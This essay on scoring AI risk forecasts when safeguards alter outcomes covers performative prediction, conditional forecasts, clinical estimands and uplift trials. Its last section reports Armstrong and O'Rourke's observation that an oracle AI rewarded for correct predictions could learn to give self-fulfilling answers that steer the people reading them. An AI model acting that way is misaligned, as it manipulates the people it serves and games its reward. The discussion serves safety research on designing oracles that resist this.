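The table shows how the outsider's view would change over a longer period, and how it would have changed if the company had released the model without safeguards.

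| Quiet years | Chance the evaluators were right, with safeguards | Chance the evaluators were right, without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 49.8% | 47.4% |
| 10 | 47.5% | 26.0% |

The director is right that a quiet year with safeguards counts against the evaluators, but the evidence is so weak that the outsider should hardly change their mind. About 105 quiet years with safeguards would provide as much evidence as ten without them.

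Even a year without safeguards or an incident would have been only weak evidence against the evaluators, since an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. The director would have needed a long run of such years to make a strong case, and if the evaluators were right, the company would have accepted a 10% risk in each one. An incident in a single year would be much stronger evidence, raising the chance that the evaluators were right from 50% to about 99%, with or without safeguards.

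Even if evaluators were exactly right that the yearly risk of an incident is 10% without safeguards and 1% with them, about 99 out of 100 years with safeguards would pass without an incident. Anyone who judged the 10% forecast by those years would nearly always rate it below a forecast that nothing would go wrong.

The evaluators can also claim too much. A quiet year does not show that the safeguards prevented an incident, because a quiet year is also likely on the director's figures. Suppose the outsider starts by considering three possibilities equally likely: the model is dangerous and the safeguards work (a 1% annual risk), the model is dangerous and the safeguards do nothing (10%), or the model was never very dangerous (0.01%). After ten quiet years, the chance that the model is dangerous and the safeguards do nothing falls from 33% to 15%. The chance that it is dangerous and the safeguards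 work rises to 40%, and the chance that it was never very dangerous rises to 44%. Ten quiet years are therefore fairly good evidence that the model is safe to use with its safeguards, though they are poor evidence about whether it needed them.

The evaluators' other forecast, a 1% annual risk with safeguards, can be tested against experience because the safeguards were put in place. If serious incidents occurred in three of the first ten years, that forecast would almost certainly be wrong, since a 1% annual risk would lead to that many only about once in 9,000 decades. But the incidents would not show whether the evaluators had underestimated the model's danger or overestimated the safeguards.

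All of these calculations assume that the risk stays the same from year to year, but attackers learn. Developers also replace their models so often that no model is likely to have a ten-year record. Observing ten models for a year each could substitute for that record only if the models had similar risks.

### GPT-2, a warning followed by full release

In 2019 OpenAI warned about GPT-2, an early language model that continued whatever text a user gave it, and withheld it. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, which gives researchers a rare chance to see what happens after a developer lifts a restriction.

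OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a much smaller version of the model. It feared that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter version to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It released two intermediate versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI described withholding the model as an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It never said how likely the harms were or when they would occur, so it made no prediction about outcomes that was precise enough to score.

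The capability claim is easier to judge, and it held up fairly well. OpenAI reported in November that people surveyed by researchers at Cornell University had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. In October, before the full release, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, had used a version of GPT-2 to submit about 1,000 fake comments to a government consultation on health insurance, which he later withdrew. People he surveyed could not tell such comments from real ones. Withholding the full model may have achieved little, however, since the version released in August had scored 6.72 in the Cornell survey.

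The harms did not appear on the scale OpenAI had feared. On the day of the full release, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though this could only refer to the smaller versions. Anyone could then download the full model and run it without supervision, and no large disinformation campaign using it came to public attention. This is much better evidence than a year without known misuse while safeguards were in place, because OpenAI no longer controlled who could use the model. It suggests that a forecast of serious and immediate harm would have overestimated the danger.

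The staged release of GPT-2 cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February 2019. By the time the full model came out in November, journalists and researchers had had nine months to prepare, and OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95% of the model's text. The delay may have helped or made no difference. Two computer science graduates had already published their own replica of the full model in August, so determined people did not have to wait for OpenAI.

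Investigators may also have missed some misuse, because machine-written spam isn't labeled as such. Suppose one person put the chance of a major campaign in the year after full release at 50%, another put it at 5%, and the two seemed equally likely to be right. If investigators would have noticed any such campaign, a year without reports lowers the chance that the more worried person was right to 34%. If they would have noticed only one campaign in five, that chance falls only to 48%, so poor detection can make it almost as hard to tell who was right as a safeguard would.

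People eventually misused language models in the way OpenAI had feared. In May 2024 the company reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that had used its later, much more capable models, although none seemed to have reached a much larger audience by using them. This doesn't show that the warning about GPT-2 was right, because that warning concerned a particular model. For the same reason, GPT-2's harmless record is weak evidence about whether evaluators are right about a model that can break into computer networks.

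### Whether anyone can refute a warning

The director in the running example could make the more serious complaint that if an incident happens, the evaluators will say they were right about the danger, and if nothing happens, they will say the safeguards worked. A warning that fits every outcome is unfalsifiable, meaning no observation could show it to be wrong, and the director could reasonably ask why the company should spend money because of it.

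Medicine has the same difficulty. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often doctors follow a model's recommendations. If they usually do and the model then appears inaccurate, this could be a sign of success and a reason to use the model more widely. But a model that wrongly flagged healthy patients could produce the same figures, because doctors would be treating people who were never going to fall ill. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) discusses a model that identifies people at risk of HIV so that doctors can offer them preventive drugs. The more infections such a model helps to prevent, the more biased the estimates of its accuracy become, so those estimates are least useful for checking the models that work best.

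The complaint is fair if the evaluators offer only the 10% figure and cite the quiet year as support, but much weaker if they explain how they reached the figure. For example, they might have estimated that, without safeguards, there was a 50% chance that a capable group would try to use the model for an attack in a given year, a 40% chance that the model would get the group past the technical obstacles, and a 50% chance that the target's defences would then fail. Multiplying these gives 10%.

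Evaluators can test the 40% estimate without waiting for an attack by giving volunteers an unprotected copy of the model, as in an uplift trial. If the volunteers succeeded 4% of the time, the overall estimate would fall to 1%, and the director would have a good argument that the warning was exaggerated. Security teams could also test the defences by attacking them with the target's permission. Such tests might undermine the evaluators' warning within weeks, whatever happened to the protected model.

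They can also make predictions about events that safeguards leave visible. They might predict that the company will block at least 20 serious attempts at misuse in the first six months, or that criminals will use a comparable model within a year of its release without protections. If neither happens, the 50% chance that a capable group would try begins to look too high. These intermediate predictions are imperfect, because skilled attackers may avoid a model they know the company monitors. But the predictions can turn out to be wrong, which the director said was impossible.

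Evaluators could still defend a failed warning by changing a different estimate. If the volunteers do badly, the evaluators might decide that real attackers are more skilled than they had assumed, and sometimes they would be right. To prevent this from becoming a habit, they have to write down their estimates, and the results that would change them, before running the tests.

The complaint is stronger for biological weapons, because no one can ethically test the last steps, and attempts are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence of how many people would try. A warning may therefore rest largely on expert judgement that no one can check against tests or experience.

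The director's estimate has the same weakness. Nobody has observed the model without its safeguards, so the quiet year confirms neither that its risk without them was 0.1% nor that it was 10%. If the director wants to remove the safeguards, the company should ask for evidence that the model is harmless without them. The past year cannot provide that evidence because the safeguards were on.

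## Making predictions that remain valid when people respond

The evaluators in the running example estimated a 10% risk without safeguards and a 1% risk with them, and the director judged the 10% figure against a year in which the safeguards were on. The evaluators might have avoided the argument by publishing a single figure that accounted for the company's reaction. In the 1950s, social scientists worked out when this is possible, and computer scientists returned to the problem in 2020. The evaluators could also have kept separate figures and defined their conditions more carefully, as medical statisticians have learned to do.

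### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because people act on predictions from a forecaster with enough authority, and their actions change the economy. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes how three scholars answered him in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied price forecasts, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can attract voters to the expected winner or to the underdog. All three concluded that a forecaster can, in principle, publish a prediction that still comes true after people respond to it.

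Suppose evaluators announce a risk *p*, and let *g*(*p*) be the true risk once everyone has responded to the announcement. The announcement is accurate if

*p* = *g*(*p*),

which mathematicians call a fixed point.

A fixed point must exist if *g* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the true risk jump. If the evaluators announce 0%, the true risk can't be lower than the announcement, and if they announce 100%, it can't be higher. As the announcement rises from 0% to 100%, the true risk therefore goes from at or above the announced figure to at or below it. Since the true risk never jumps, the two must be equal at some point.

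A strict threshold produces such a jump. Suppose the company adds safeguards only when the announced risk is at least 5%. If the evaluators announce 10%, the company adds safeguards and the true risk is 1%. If they correct the figure to 1%, the company leaves the safeguards off and the true risk is 10%. No other figure can be accurate either, because the true risk is always 1% or 10%.

A reader's comment on the essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* imagines that you predict your own half-marathon time and a friend deliberately tries to thwart the prediction. The reader considers such cases unusual and very different from predicting, say, how much the planet will warm. But organisations often deliberately adopt strict rules for responding to predictions. British guidelines tell doctors to consider statins, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, for anyone whose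 estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 10%, according to *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*. AI developers' capability thresholds are similar, although most concern what a model can do rather than the probability of harm.

A less rigid company might become steadily more likely to add safeguards as the announced risk rises. Suppose its response makes the true risk

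*g*(*p*) = 0.10 − 0.5*p*

for announcements up to 18%, at which point the company is certain to add them. Solving *p* = 0.10 − 0.5*p* gives a fixed point of about 6.7%. If the evaluators announce 6.7%, the company has a 37% chance of adding safeguards, so the overall risk is 0.37 × 1% + 0.63 × 10%, which is again 6.7%.

| Announced risk | True risk with the strict rule | True risk with the gradual response |
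|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 1% | 7.5% |
| 6.7% | 1% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 17.5% | 1% | 1.25% |

The evaluators could find the fixed point by repeatedly revising a draft. They start with 10%, work out that announcing 10% would lead to a risk of 5%, and change the draft to 5%. Announcing 5% would lead to 7.5%, announcing 7.5% would lead to 6.25%, and so on. Each revision halves the draft's distance from the fixed point of 6.7%.

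Repeatedly revising the prediction can fail if the company reacts too strongly. Suppose the true risk is 10% with no announcement and falls by 1.5 points for each percentage point announced, to a minimum of 1%. The announced and true risks then match at 4%, but an evaluator who starts by announcing 10% would revise to 1%, then to 8.5%, then back to 1%, and never reach 4%. The evaluator would have to solve for the matching value directly.

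A self-fulfilling prediction may have several fixed points, and publishing a forecast can do serious harm even if it proves accurate. For example, a sound bank survives if its customers expect it to survive, but can fail if they expect it to fail. Either forecast comes true, but the forecast of failure ruins the bank. The hypothetical intensive-care model that ended up predicting no chance of survival had also reached a fixed point, because the hospital never offered those patients the treatment that might have saved them.

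### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) extended this idea to machine learning in *Performative Prediction*, where one model makes predictions about many people. In their example, a bank expects a borrower to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call predictions that change their own targets "performative". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the term comes from the philosophy of language. Someone who says "I apologize" is performing an apology, not describing one.

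Let *θ* stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Let *D*(*θ*) be the distribution of data that results when people use the model, and let *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) be the model's error on a case *z*. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

"Risk" here means prediction error, not risk of harm. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of the available models. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that the stable model produces. Developers who retrain a stable model on those data get the same model.

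The stable forecast can differ considerably from the optimal one, as the gradual response shows. Suppose the evaluators' penalty is the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an incident and 0 for a quiet year. The stable forecast is the fixed point, 6.7%, and its expected penalty is 0.062. The optimal forecast is 17.5%, with an expected penalty of 0.039. If the evaluators announce 17.5%, the company is almost certain to add safeguards, and the true risk drops to 1.25%. The announcement is then far too high, but its expected penalty is lower than the stable forecast's because a quiet year has become so likely.

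Under the strict rule, an evaluator who wanted only a good score would therefore exaggerate, announcing 5%, the lowest figure that triggers safeguards, although the true risk would then be 1%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or predicting the existing world better, from steering, or pushing the world into a state that is easier to predict.

Steering happens to prevent harm in these examples because a protected model is both safer and more predictable. It could be deadly in intensive care, where a doctor who predicted death for every comatose patient and then withdrew treatment would have an almost perfect score. Exaggeration may also stop working after a while. The basic theory assumes people always respond to the same model in the same way, but a company that discovers its evaluators are inflating their figures will probably start to discount them.

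Perdomo and colleagues also prove when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. Their condition is

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

The number *ε* limits how strongly the data respond to the model. When the parameters change, the distribution of the data shifts by at most *ε* times as much. The earth mover's distance measures this shift as the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, treating probability as a pile of earth. The other two numbers describe the error function. *γ* is its minimum upward curvature, and *β* limits how quickly its slope changes when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*.

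For squared error, *γ* and *β* are equal, so *ε* must be less than 1. In the gradual example, *ε* is 0.5, so each revision halved the distance to the fixed point. For the company that overreacted, *ε* is 1.5. The strict rule has no finite *ε*, because an arbitrarily small change in the announcement can move the true risk by nine percentage points. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of their assumptions does not hold. They also show that, for suitable error functions, the stable and optimal models are close together when the response is weak.

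A stable model is easier to recognise than an optimal one. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that developers can test for stability by checking whether retraining on the data they already have changes the model. To confirm that a model is optimal, developers would need to know how the world would respond to every alternative model.

### Calibrated forecasts that nobody should want

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can be calibrated even when a small change in the forecast abruptly changes how people respond. His method requires the forecaster to choose which forecast to announce partly at random.

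Under the strict rule, for example, the evaluators could announce 5% with a probability of five in nine and 4.99% with a probability of four in nine. The company adds safeguards in the first case and not in the second, so the average risk is

5/9 × 1% + 4/9 × 10% = 5%.

If the evaluators did this for many models, their forecasts, rounded to the nearest percentage point, would match the incident rate of 5%. This calibration would be excellent, but four in nine models would go without safeguards because of a random difference of a hundredth of a percentage point. If the evaluators always announced 5%, their forecasts would be badly calibrated, but the incident rate would be only 1%.

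Perdomo reaches the same conclusion with a hypothetical event whose probability is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecaster announces. A forecaster can be almost perfectly calibrated by choosing at random between 50% and a slightly higher figure, but the average squared error is then about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. If the forecaster always announced 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and the error would be about 0.01.

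The method also needs many forecasts because it adjusts each one based on earlier errors. Those errors typically shrink in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of forecasts, so reducing them to a tenth takes a hundred times as many forecasts. Evaluators who publish a few warnings a year would not make enough forecasts in their lifetimes to benefit.

Calculating a fixed point directly requires knowing *g*, which researchers can seldom learn from past records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that if a model always gives the same prediction for people with the same characteristics, researchers may be unable to tell from the data whether those characteristics or the prediction caused the outcome. For example, if borrowers with unstable incomes get pessimistic predictions, their later defaults could be due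 to their incomes or to the predictions. Researchers can separate the two effects if the predictions vary at random. They can sometimes do so if the model sorts people into a few categories, because nearly identical borrowers on either side of a boundary get different predictions. Both methods require a record of the predictions.

For AI models, random variation would mean announcing different risks for equally dangerous models and watching how the developers reacted, which few evaluators would agree to do. Evaluators could instead ask a company what it would do at each level of announced risk, but companies change their policies and don't always follow them.

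Even a correctly calculated fixed point may not help the company make its decision. A forecast of 6.7% could mean that the model is fairly dangerous and the company will probably add safeguards, or that the model is much less dangerous and the company won't add them. The essay on self-defeating predictions points out that experienced decision-makers can handle forecasts that already include their own actions. The footballer Mohamed Salah knows that Liverpool are usually the favourites, but he still tries to score. But a director who sees a 1% forecast might well conclude that the company can avoid paying for the safeguards, especially if nobody has explained that the forecast assumes they will be in place.

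### Separate forecasts for separate responses

Evaluators can make conditional forecasts without knowing *g*, because the company's decision only determines which figure applies. Announcing the 10% figure may persuade the company to add safeguards, but it does not change how dangerous the model would have been without them.

The essay recommends conditional forecasts for catastrophic risks in general, using climate change as an example. Governments and companies have invested heavily in green technology, partly because scientists predicted severe harm, so the worst predictions probably won't come true. But if scientists published only forecasts that allowed for this investment, they might weaken the concern that motivates it. Conditional forecasts let them warn people about what will happen without action and still give an honest estimate of what will happen with it.

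Stating the conditions can also show what forecasters disagree about. Suppose two forecasters both accept the 10% and 1% figures, but one puts the chance that the company will add safeguards at 90% and the other at 20%. Their overall forecasts are 1.9% and 8.2%. The gap comes entirely from their disagreement about what the company will do, though it looks like a disagreement about how dangerous the model is. The essay suggests that such unstated assumptions explain part of the wide variation in predictions of AI risk.

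A third forecast, for the case in which the safeguards fail, is often useful. Suppose there is a 5% chance that attackers find a reliable way around the safeguards, in which case the risk is 10%, as it would be without them. If the safeguards hold, the risk is about 0.5%. The overall risk with safeguards is then

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.5% ≈ 1%.

About half of the remaining risk comes from the unlikely case in which the safeguards fail. The company might therefore reduce risk more by detecting failures quickly than by making a working filter slightly stricter. It could not have learned this from the 1% figure alone.

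Conditional forecasts can still affect the outcomes they predict. If publishing the evaluation attracts attackers, the risk without safeguards might rise from 10% to 12%. The evaluators can condition on publication too and forecast 12%, but then they have to predict how attackers will respond, which is a smaller version of the fixed-point problem. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in banking. A bank could make its default predictions conditional on the interest rate, but customers could still change their finances to get a better score.

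### Five ways to handle a later intervention

Researchers running drug trials must decide how to handle patients who start taking another medicine partway through. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the American drug regulator's edition of an international guideline, calls such a change an intercurrent event. The term covers any event after treatment begins, including death, that affects what the measurements mean or whether they exist. Under the guideline, researchers should define exactly what they want to estimate, called the estimand, and specify how that definition accounts for these events before they choose a statistical method.

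The guideline lists five strategies. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) adapts four of them to medical predictions, which are difficult because some patients start treatment after the doctor has estimated their risk. Developers create the same difficulty when they add safeguards after an evaluation.

| Strategy for predictions | Medical example | AI equivalent |
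|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | Risk of a heart attack, whether or not the patient later takes statins | Risk of a serious incident, whether or not the developer later adds safeguards |
| Composite | Risk of a heart attack, cardiovascular death or a procedure to reopen an artery | Risk of a serious incident or an intervention to prevent one |
| While untreated | Risk of dying while waiting for a liver transplant | Risk of a serious incident before the developer adds safeguards |
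| Hypothetical | Chance of a natural pregnancy if the couple never has IVF | Risk of a serious incident if the developer never adds safeguards |

The fifth strategy, principal stratum, covers only patients who would never start the extra treatment, whichever treatment the trial assigned. An AI version might cover only models whose developers would refuse to add safeguards whatever the evaluators reported. Nobody can reliably identify those developers in advance. Van Geloven and colleagues left this strategy out because it has no direct counterpart in prediction.

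The choice of strategy can change the answer a great deal. Suppose developers release 1,000 similar models without special safeguards, and 10% of unprotected models cause a serious incident every six months. In the first six months, 100 models cause incidents. The developers then protect 800 of the remaining 900 models, which lowers the six-month risk for those 800 to 1%. In the second six months, the protected models cause eight incidents and the unprotected ones cause ten.

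All of the following are correct answers to the question "What was the risk over the year?"

- Ignoring safeguards, 118 models caused an incident, so the risk was 11.8%.
- The composite risk was 91%, because 110 models caused an incident while unprotected and developers added safeguards to another 800.
- The risk while unprotected was 11%, counting only the 110 incidents that happened without safeguards.
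- The hypothetical risk was 19%, since 90 of the remaining 900 models would have caused an incident in the second half of the year if developers had protected none of them.

The 19% estimate assumes that the 800 models were as dangerous as the 100 that developers left unprotected. If developers chose the most dangerous models to protect, the estimate is too low.

Analysts sometimes estimate the wrong one of these quantities by accident. Van Geloven and colleagues describe studies that stopped following liver patients when they received a transplant and treated them as if they had dropped out, which overestimated how many people actually died on the waiting list. An analyst who did the same with the 1,000 models would report the risk while unprotected as 19% instead of 11%.

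The composite strategy counts a precaution as if it were a harm, which makes more sense when the intervention shows that harm was imminent. If a company shuts down a model while criminals are using it to break into a hospital, counting the shutdown together with completed attacks gives a better idea of the danger, but counting every routine filter would not.

Van Geloven and colleagues argue that only the hypothetical strategy can guide the decision to start treatment. The other three assume that doctors will keep treating patients as they did in the past, which may no longer be true once doctors use the forecast to decide on treatment. For instance, a patient's predicted risk while untreated may be low only because doctors used to start treatment quickly.

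The heart-risk calculator QRISK3 shows how this can mislead doctors. Its developers used records of people who were not taking statins at first, but ignored whether those people started later. Suppose a woman's risk without statins is 12%, and half of the similar patients in the records later took a drug that halved their risk. The calculator would give her a risk of 9%. That is below the 10% threshold, so her doctor might not offer her the drug, even though the figure is low partly because similar patients took it.

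An AI developer could make the same mistake with incident records from models that had filters.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

The most serious objection to conditional forecasts is that nobody can compare the 10% forecast with an outcome if the company always adds safeguards. The fixed-point forecast at least applies to what actually happens.

Researchers can sometimes score a conditional forecast when the condition applied to only some cases. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025) do this in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* for a model that predicts the risk of cardiovascular disease without statins. They measure the model's errors among people who didn't take statins, giving more weight to those who resemble statin users. If people with certain characteristics had a one in five chance of going without the drug, each of them who did so counts as five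 people. The method can measure a model's accuracy even if the model is badly designed.

Predicting what would happen without treatment depends on three assumptions. Exchangeability means that researchers have recorded everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Consistency means that the outcome recorded for an untreated patient is the one that the hypothetical condition "no treatment" would have produced. Positivity means that every kind of patient had some chance of going untreated. Positivity fails if developers protect every model that evaluators flag, because no flagged model then goes unprotected, and weighting cannot make up for the missing cases.

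An evaluator could therefore announce a 40% risk without safeguards instead of 10% and never get a worse score. This is a weakness, but scoring a single forecast of the final outcome also gave the evaluator a reason to exaggerate. Evaluators have less reason to exaggerate if others can test the estimates behind the figure. Others can also estimate indirectly what would have happened without safeguards, for example from comparable models that developers released without them.

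The company can still check the 1% forecast against experience, and if it proves badly wrong, the company has good reason to doubt the 10% figure too. But an accurate 1% forecast is weaker evidence for the 10% figure, because an evaluator could understand filters very well and know little about what criminals would do without them.

### What "without safeguards" should mean

A forecast for a world where nobody responds may be useless because such a world could never exist. If a company released a dangerous model without safeguards, software firms would still repair the flaws it exposed, the police would still investigate, and the company would probably intervene after the first serious incident. The philosopher Stefan Schubert calls the tendency to underestimate how much people will adapt to a danger "sleepwalk bias".

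Evaluators can keep a forecast valid when people respond by specifying what the company does and assuming everyone else responds as they normally would. For example, they might assume that the company releases the model to all its customers with ordinary monitoring, adds no special biological filters and can still withdraw the model after an incident. The resulting forecast of harm would probably be lower than one that assumes nobody does anything for a year, and it would describe a choice the company could make.

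Vague conditions also make it harder to compare forecasts. "Without safeguards" could mean without filters, without refusal training or without limits on who may use the model, and the risk could differ in each case. Boyer and colleagues warn about this problem in medicine, where a single label in a patient's record can cover several versions of a treatment.

The most useful alternative to forecast is often a weaker or later safeguard. Van Geloven and colleagues note that a hypothetical forecast could assume treatment starts after a year instead of never. Evaluators could similarly forecast the risk if the company adds filters three months after release. If most of the danger comes in the first few weeks, before defenders have adapted, the predicted risk would be almost as high as with no filters, so the company would know it needed them sooner.

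### When readers drop the condition

People often remember a predicted number without the condition it depends on. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, point out that doctors who use a risk score to choose patients for treatment implicitly assume that it gives the risk without treatment. That assumption is often wrong, and the score's developers never stated it.

Dropping the condition from the 10% forecast makes the evaluators look alarmist when nothing happens. Dropping it from the 1% forecast is more dangerous, because someone may conclude that the model is harmless and remove the safeguards that kept the risk low. Publishing both figures together makes these mistakes less likely, though a journalist with room for only one number will probably choose the larger.

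A single forecast that already accounts for how people will respond avoids part of this problem, because it has no stated condition for readers to forget. But it is accurate only if people respond as the evaluators expected, and readers can forget this assumption too.

### Using both kinds of forecast

A company deciding whether to add safeguards needs conditional forecasts of the risk with and without them, because the difference is the benefit of adding them. A government deciding how many emergency workers to train needs a forecast of the overall risk, because it will have to deal with any incidents that happen after the company decides.

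The two solutions also overlap mathematically. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) considers a model that predicts what would happen if nobody used it. Under certain assumptions, such a model is performatively stable if its developers correct for the effect of its use each time they retrain it. It does not generally have the lowest performative risk, because it isn't designed to steer anyone.

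The government can calculate the overall risk from the evaluators' conditional forecasts and its own estimate of what the company will do. For example, the evaluators might forecast a 1% risk if the company adds safeguards and a 10% risk if it does not. If the government thinks there is a 90% chance that the company will add them, the overall risk is 1.9%. If the company then announces that it will not, the government can change its forecast to 10% without asking the evaluators for a new assessment. Had the evaluators published only the 1.9% figure, the government could not have worked out the two conditional forecasts.

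## Estimating the harm that mitigations prevented

The harm that a mitigation prevented is the harm that would have happened without it minus the harm that did happen. The evaluators and the director in the running example cannot observe what would have happened, but they can estimate it in at least seven ways.

| Method | What it produces | What has to be true | Acceptable for severe harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
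| Test the unprotected model in a safe setting | The model's uplift on a harmless version of the task | The task and the volunteers resemble the real ones | Yes, except for the last steps |
| Hide some forecasts from decision-makers | The outcome when nobody responds to the forecast | Nobody learns of the danger in another way | No |
| Compare places where the response was weaker | A rate of harm with less protection | The places are otherwise similar and don't affect one another | Yes, if researchers only observe |
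| Reweight records of unprotected cases | The rate of harm if every case had gone unprotected | People handled similar cases differently | Yes |
| Ask experts about each case | A probability of harm for each case | Experts can judge outcomes that nobody has seen | Yes |
| Simulate the world without the mitigation | The size and course of the avoided harm | The simulation's rules still hold in that world | Yes |
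| Count blocked attempts and near misses | The expected number of incidents prevented | Someone can estimate how often the attempts would have succeeded | Yes |

### Testing the unprotected model

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory, held near Boston in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed their samples didn't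 know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial found no significant uplift.

With so few successes, though, the study could easily have missed an effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI hinders people, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it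 fits other signs of a modest benefit. People with AI were more likely to succeed at growing cells (69% against 55%), and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

The models ran without safety classifiers. Switching off classifiers does not undo refusal training, so the trial doesn't necessarily show how much a helpful-only version would have helped the same people. The trial is the right comparison for estimating what the classifiers alone prevent, but its figure could be too low as an estimate of what all the safeguards prevent.

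Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend deciding in advance how large an uplift would be dangerous, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If a trial finds no significant difference, researchers should then test whether the data rule out an uplift of that size. The paper uses a fivefold uplift as an example. The Boston trial rules out a fivefold uplift for its participants and tasks, but not a twofold one.

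Estimating prevented harm from an uplift ratio also requires an estimate of how many attacks would occur without AI. Suppose novices using other tools would carry out an average of 0.1 successful attacks over some period. An uplift of 1.42 would raise that average to 0.142, so safeguards that removed all the uplift would prevent 0.042 attacks. With an uplift of 2.62, they would prevent 0.162. This calculation leaves out people who would attempt an attack only because they had an AI model to help, and researchers cannot count them in a trial with recruited volunteers.

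The choice of task affects the estimate at least as much as the statistics do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the Boston result with an earlier study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus. Writing a plan is easier to test than carrying it out, but a developer that tested only planning would have credited its safeguards with preventing far more harm. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may fail to notice when a model is wrong, and that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

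Trials like this are acceptable because the tasks are harmless, but using harmless tasks also limits what the trials can show. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project. The models tested are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who may get more out of the same model because they can spot its mistakes.

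### Hiding the forecast

Another way to learn what happens when nobody responds to a forecast is to hide it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. If such an AI earned a reward whenever its predictions came true, it could learn to give answers that make themselves come true. In their design, chance occasionally decides that nobody will see the answer. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the prediction. Whenever people do see the answer, the AI gets no reward. Its reward is

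*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, *F* is the outcome and *o* is the prediction. *S* is a proper scoring rule, such as −(*F* − *o*)², which gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the true expected value. The AI therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. Only a public prediction of 10.5 would have matched that company's actual profit. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions stayed hidden, but not when they were public, because it had learned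 to predict what each company would earn if no prediction were published.

To use this method on warnings about AI models, evaluators would have to withhold some warnings from the developer. If each model's annual risk of an incident without safeguards really is 10%, they would need to stay silent about 29 dangerous models to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident in a year, and they should expect about three. Nobody could justify withholding warnings about biological weapons or attacks on hospitals, but the method might be reasonable for minor harms. For example, a company could switch off a spam filter for a random 1% of accounts and count the extra spam.

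A model may also be protected even when the warning about it is hidden. The developer may add safeguards out of habit or because a competitor did. Another evaluator may reach the same conclusion and publish it. Armstrong and O'Rourke see a similar problem with their own design. If people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second AI the same question, the first AI may predict what they will do with the second answer.

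Some later designs don't hide any answers in the real world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the original idea as two linked worlds, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The AI's reward depends only on the world without readers, so it gains nothing by influencing the other. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), answers go unread only in the imagined world that the AI uses to plan. The paper notes that people who ask about future risks usually want self-defeating predictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests having an AI make predictions about a simulated world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

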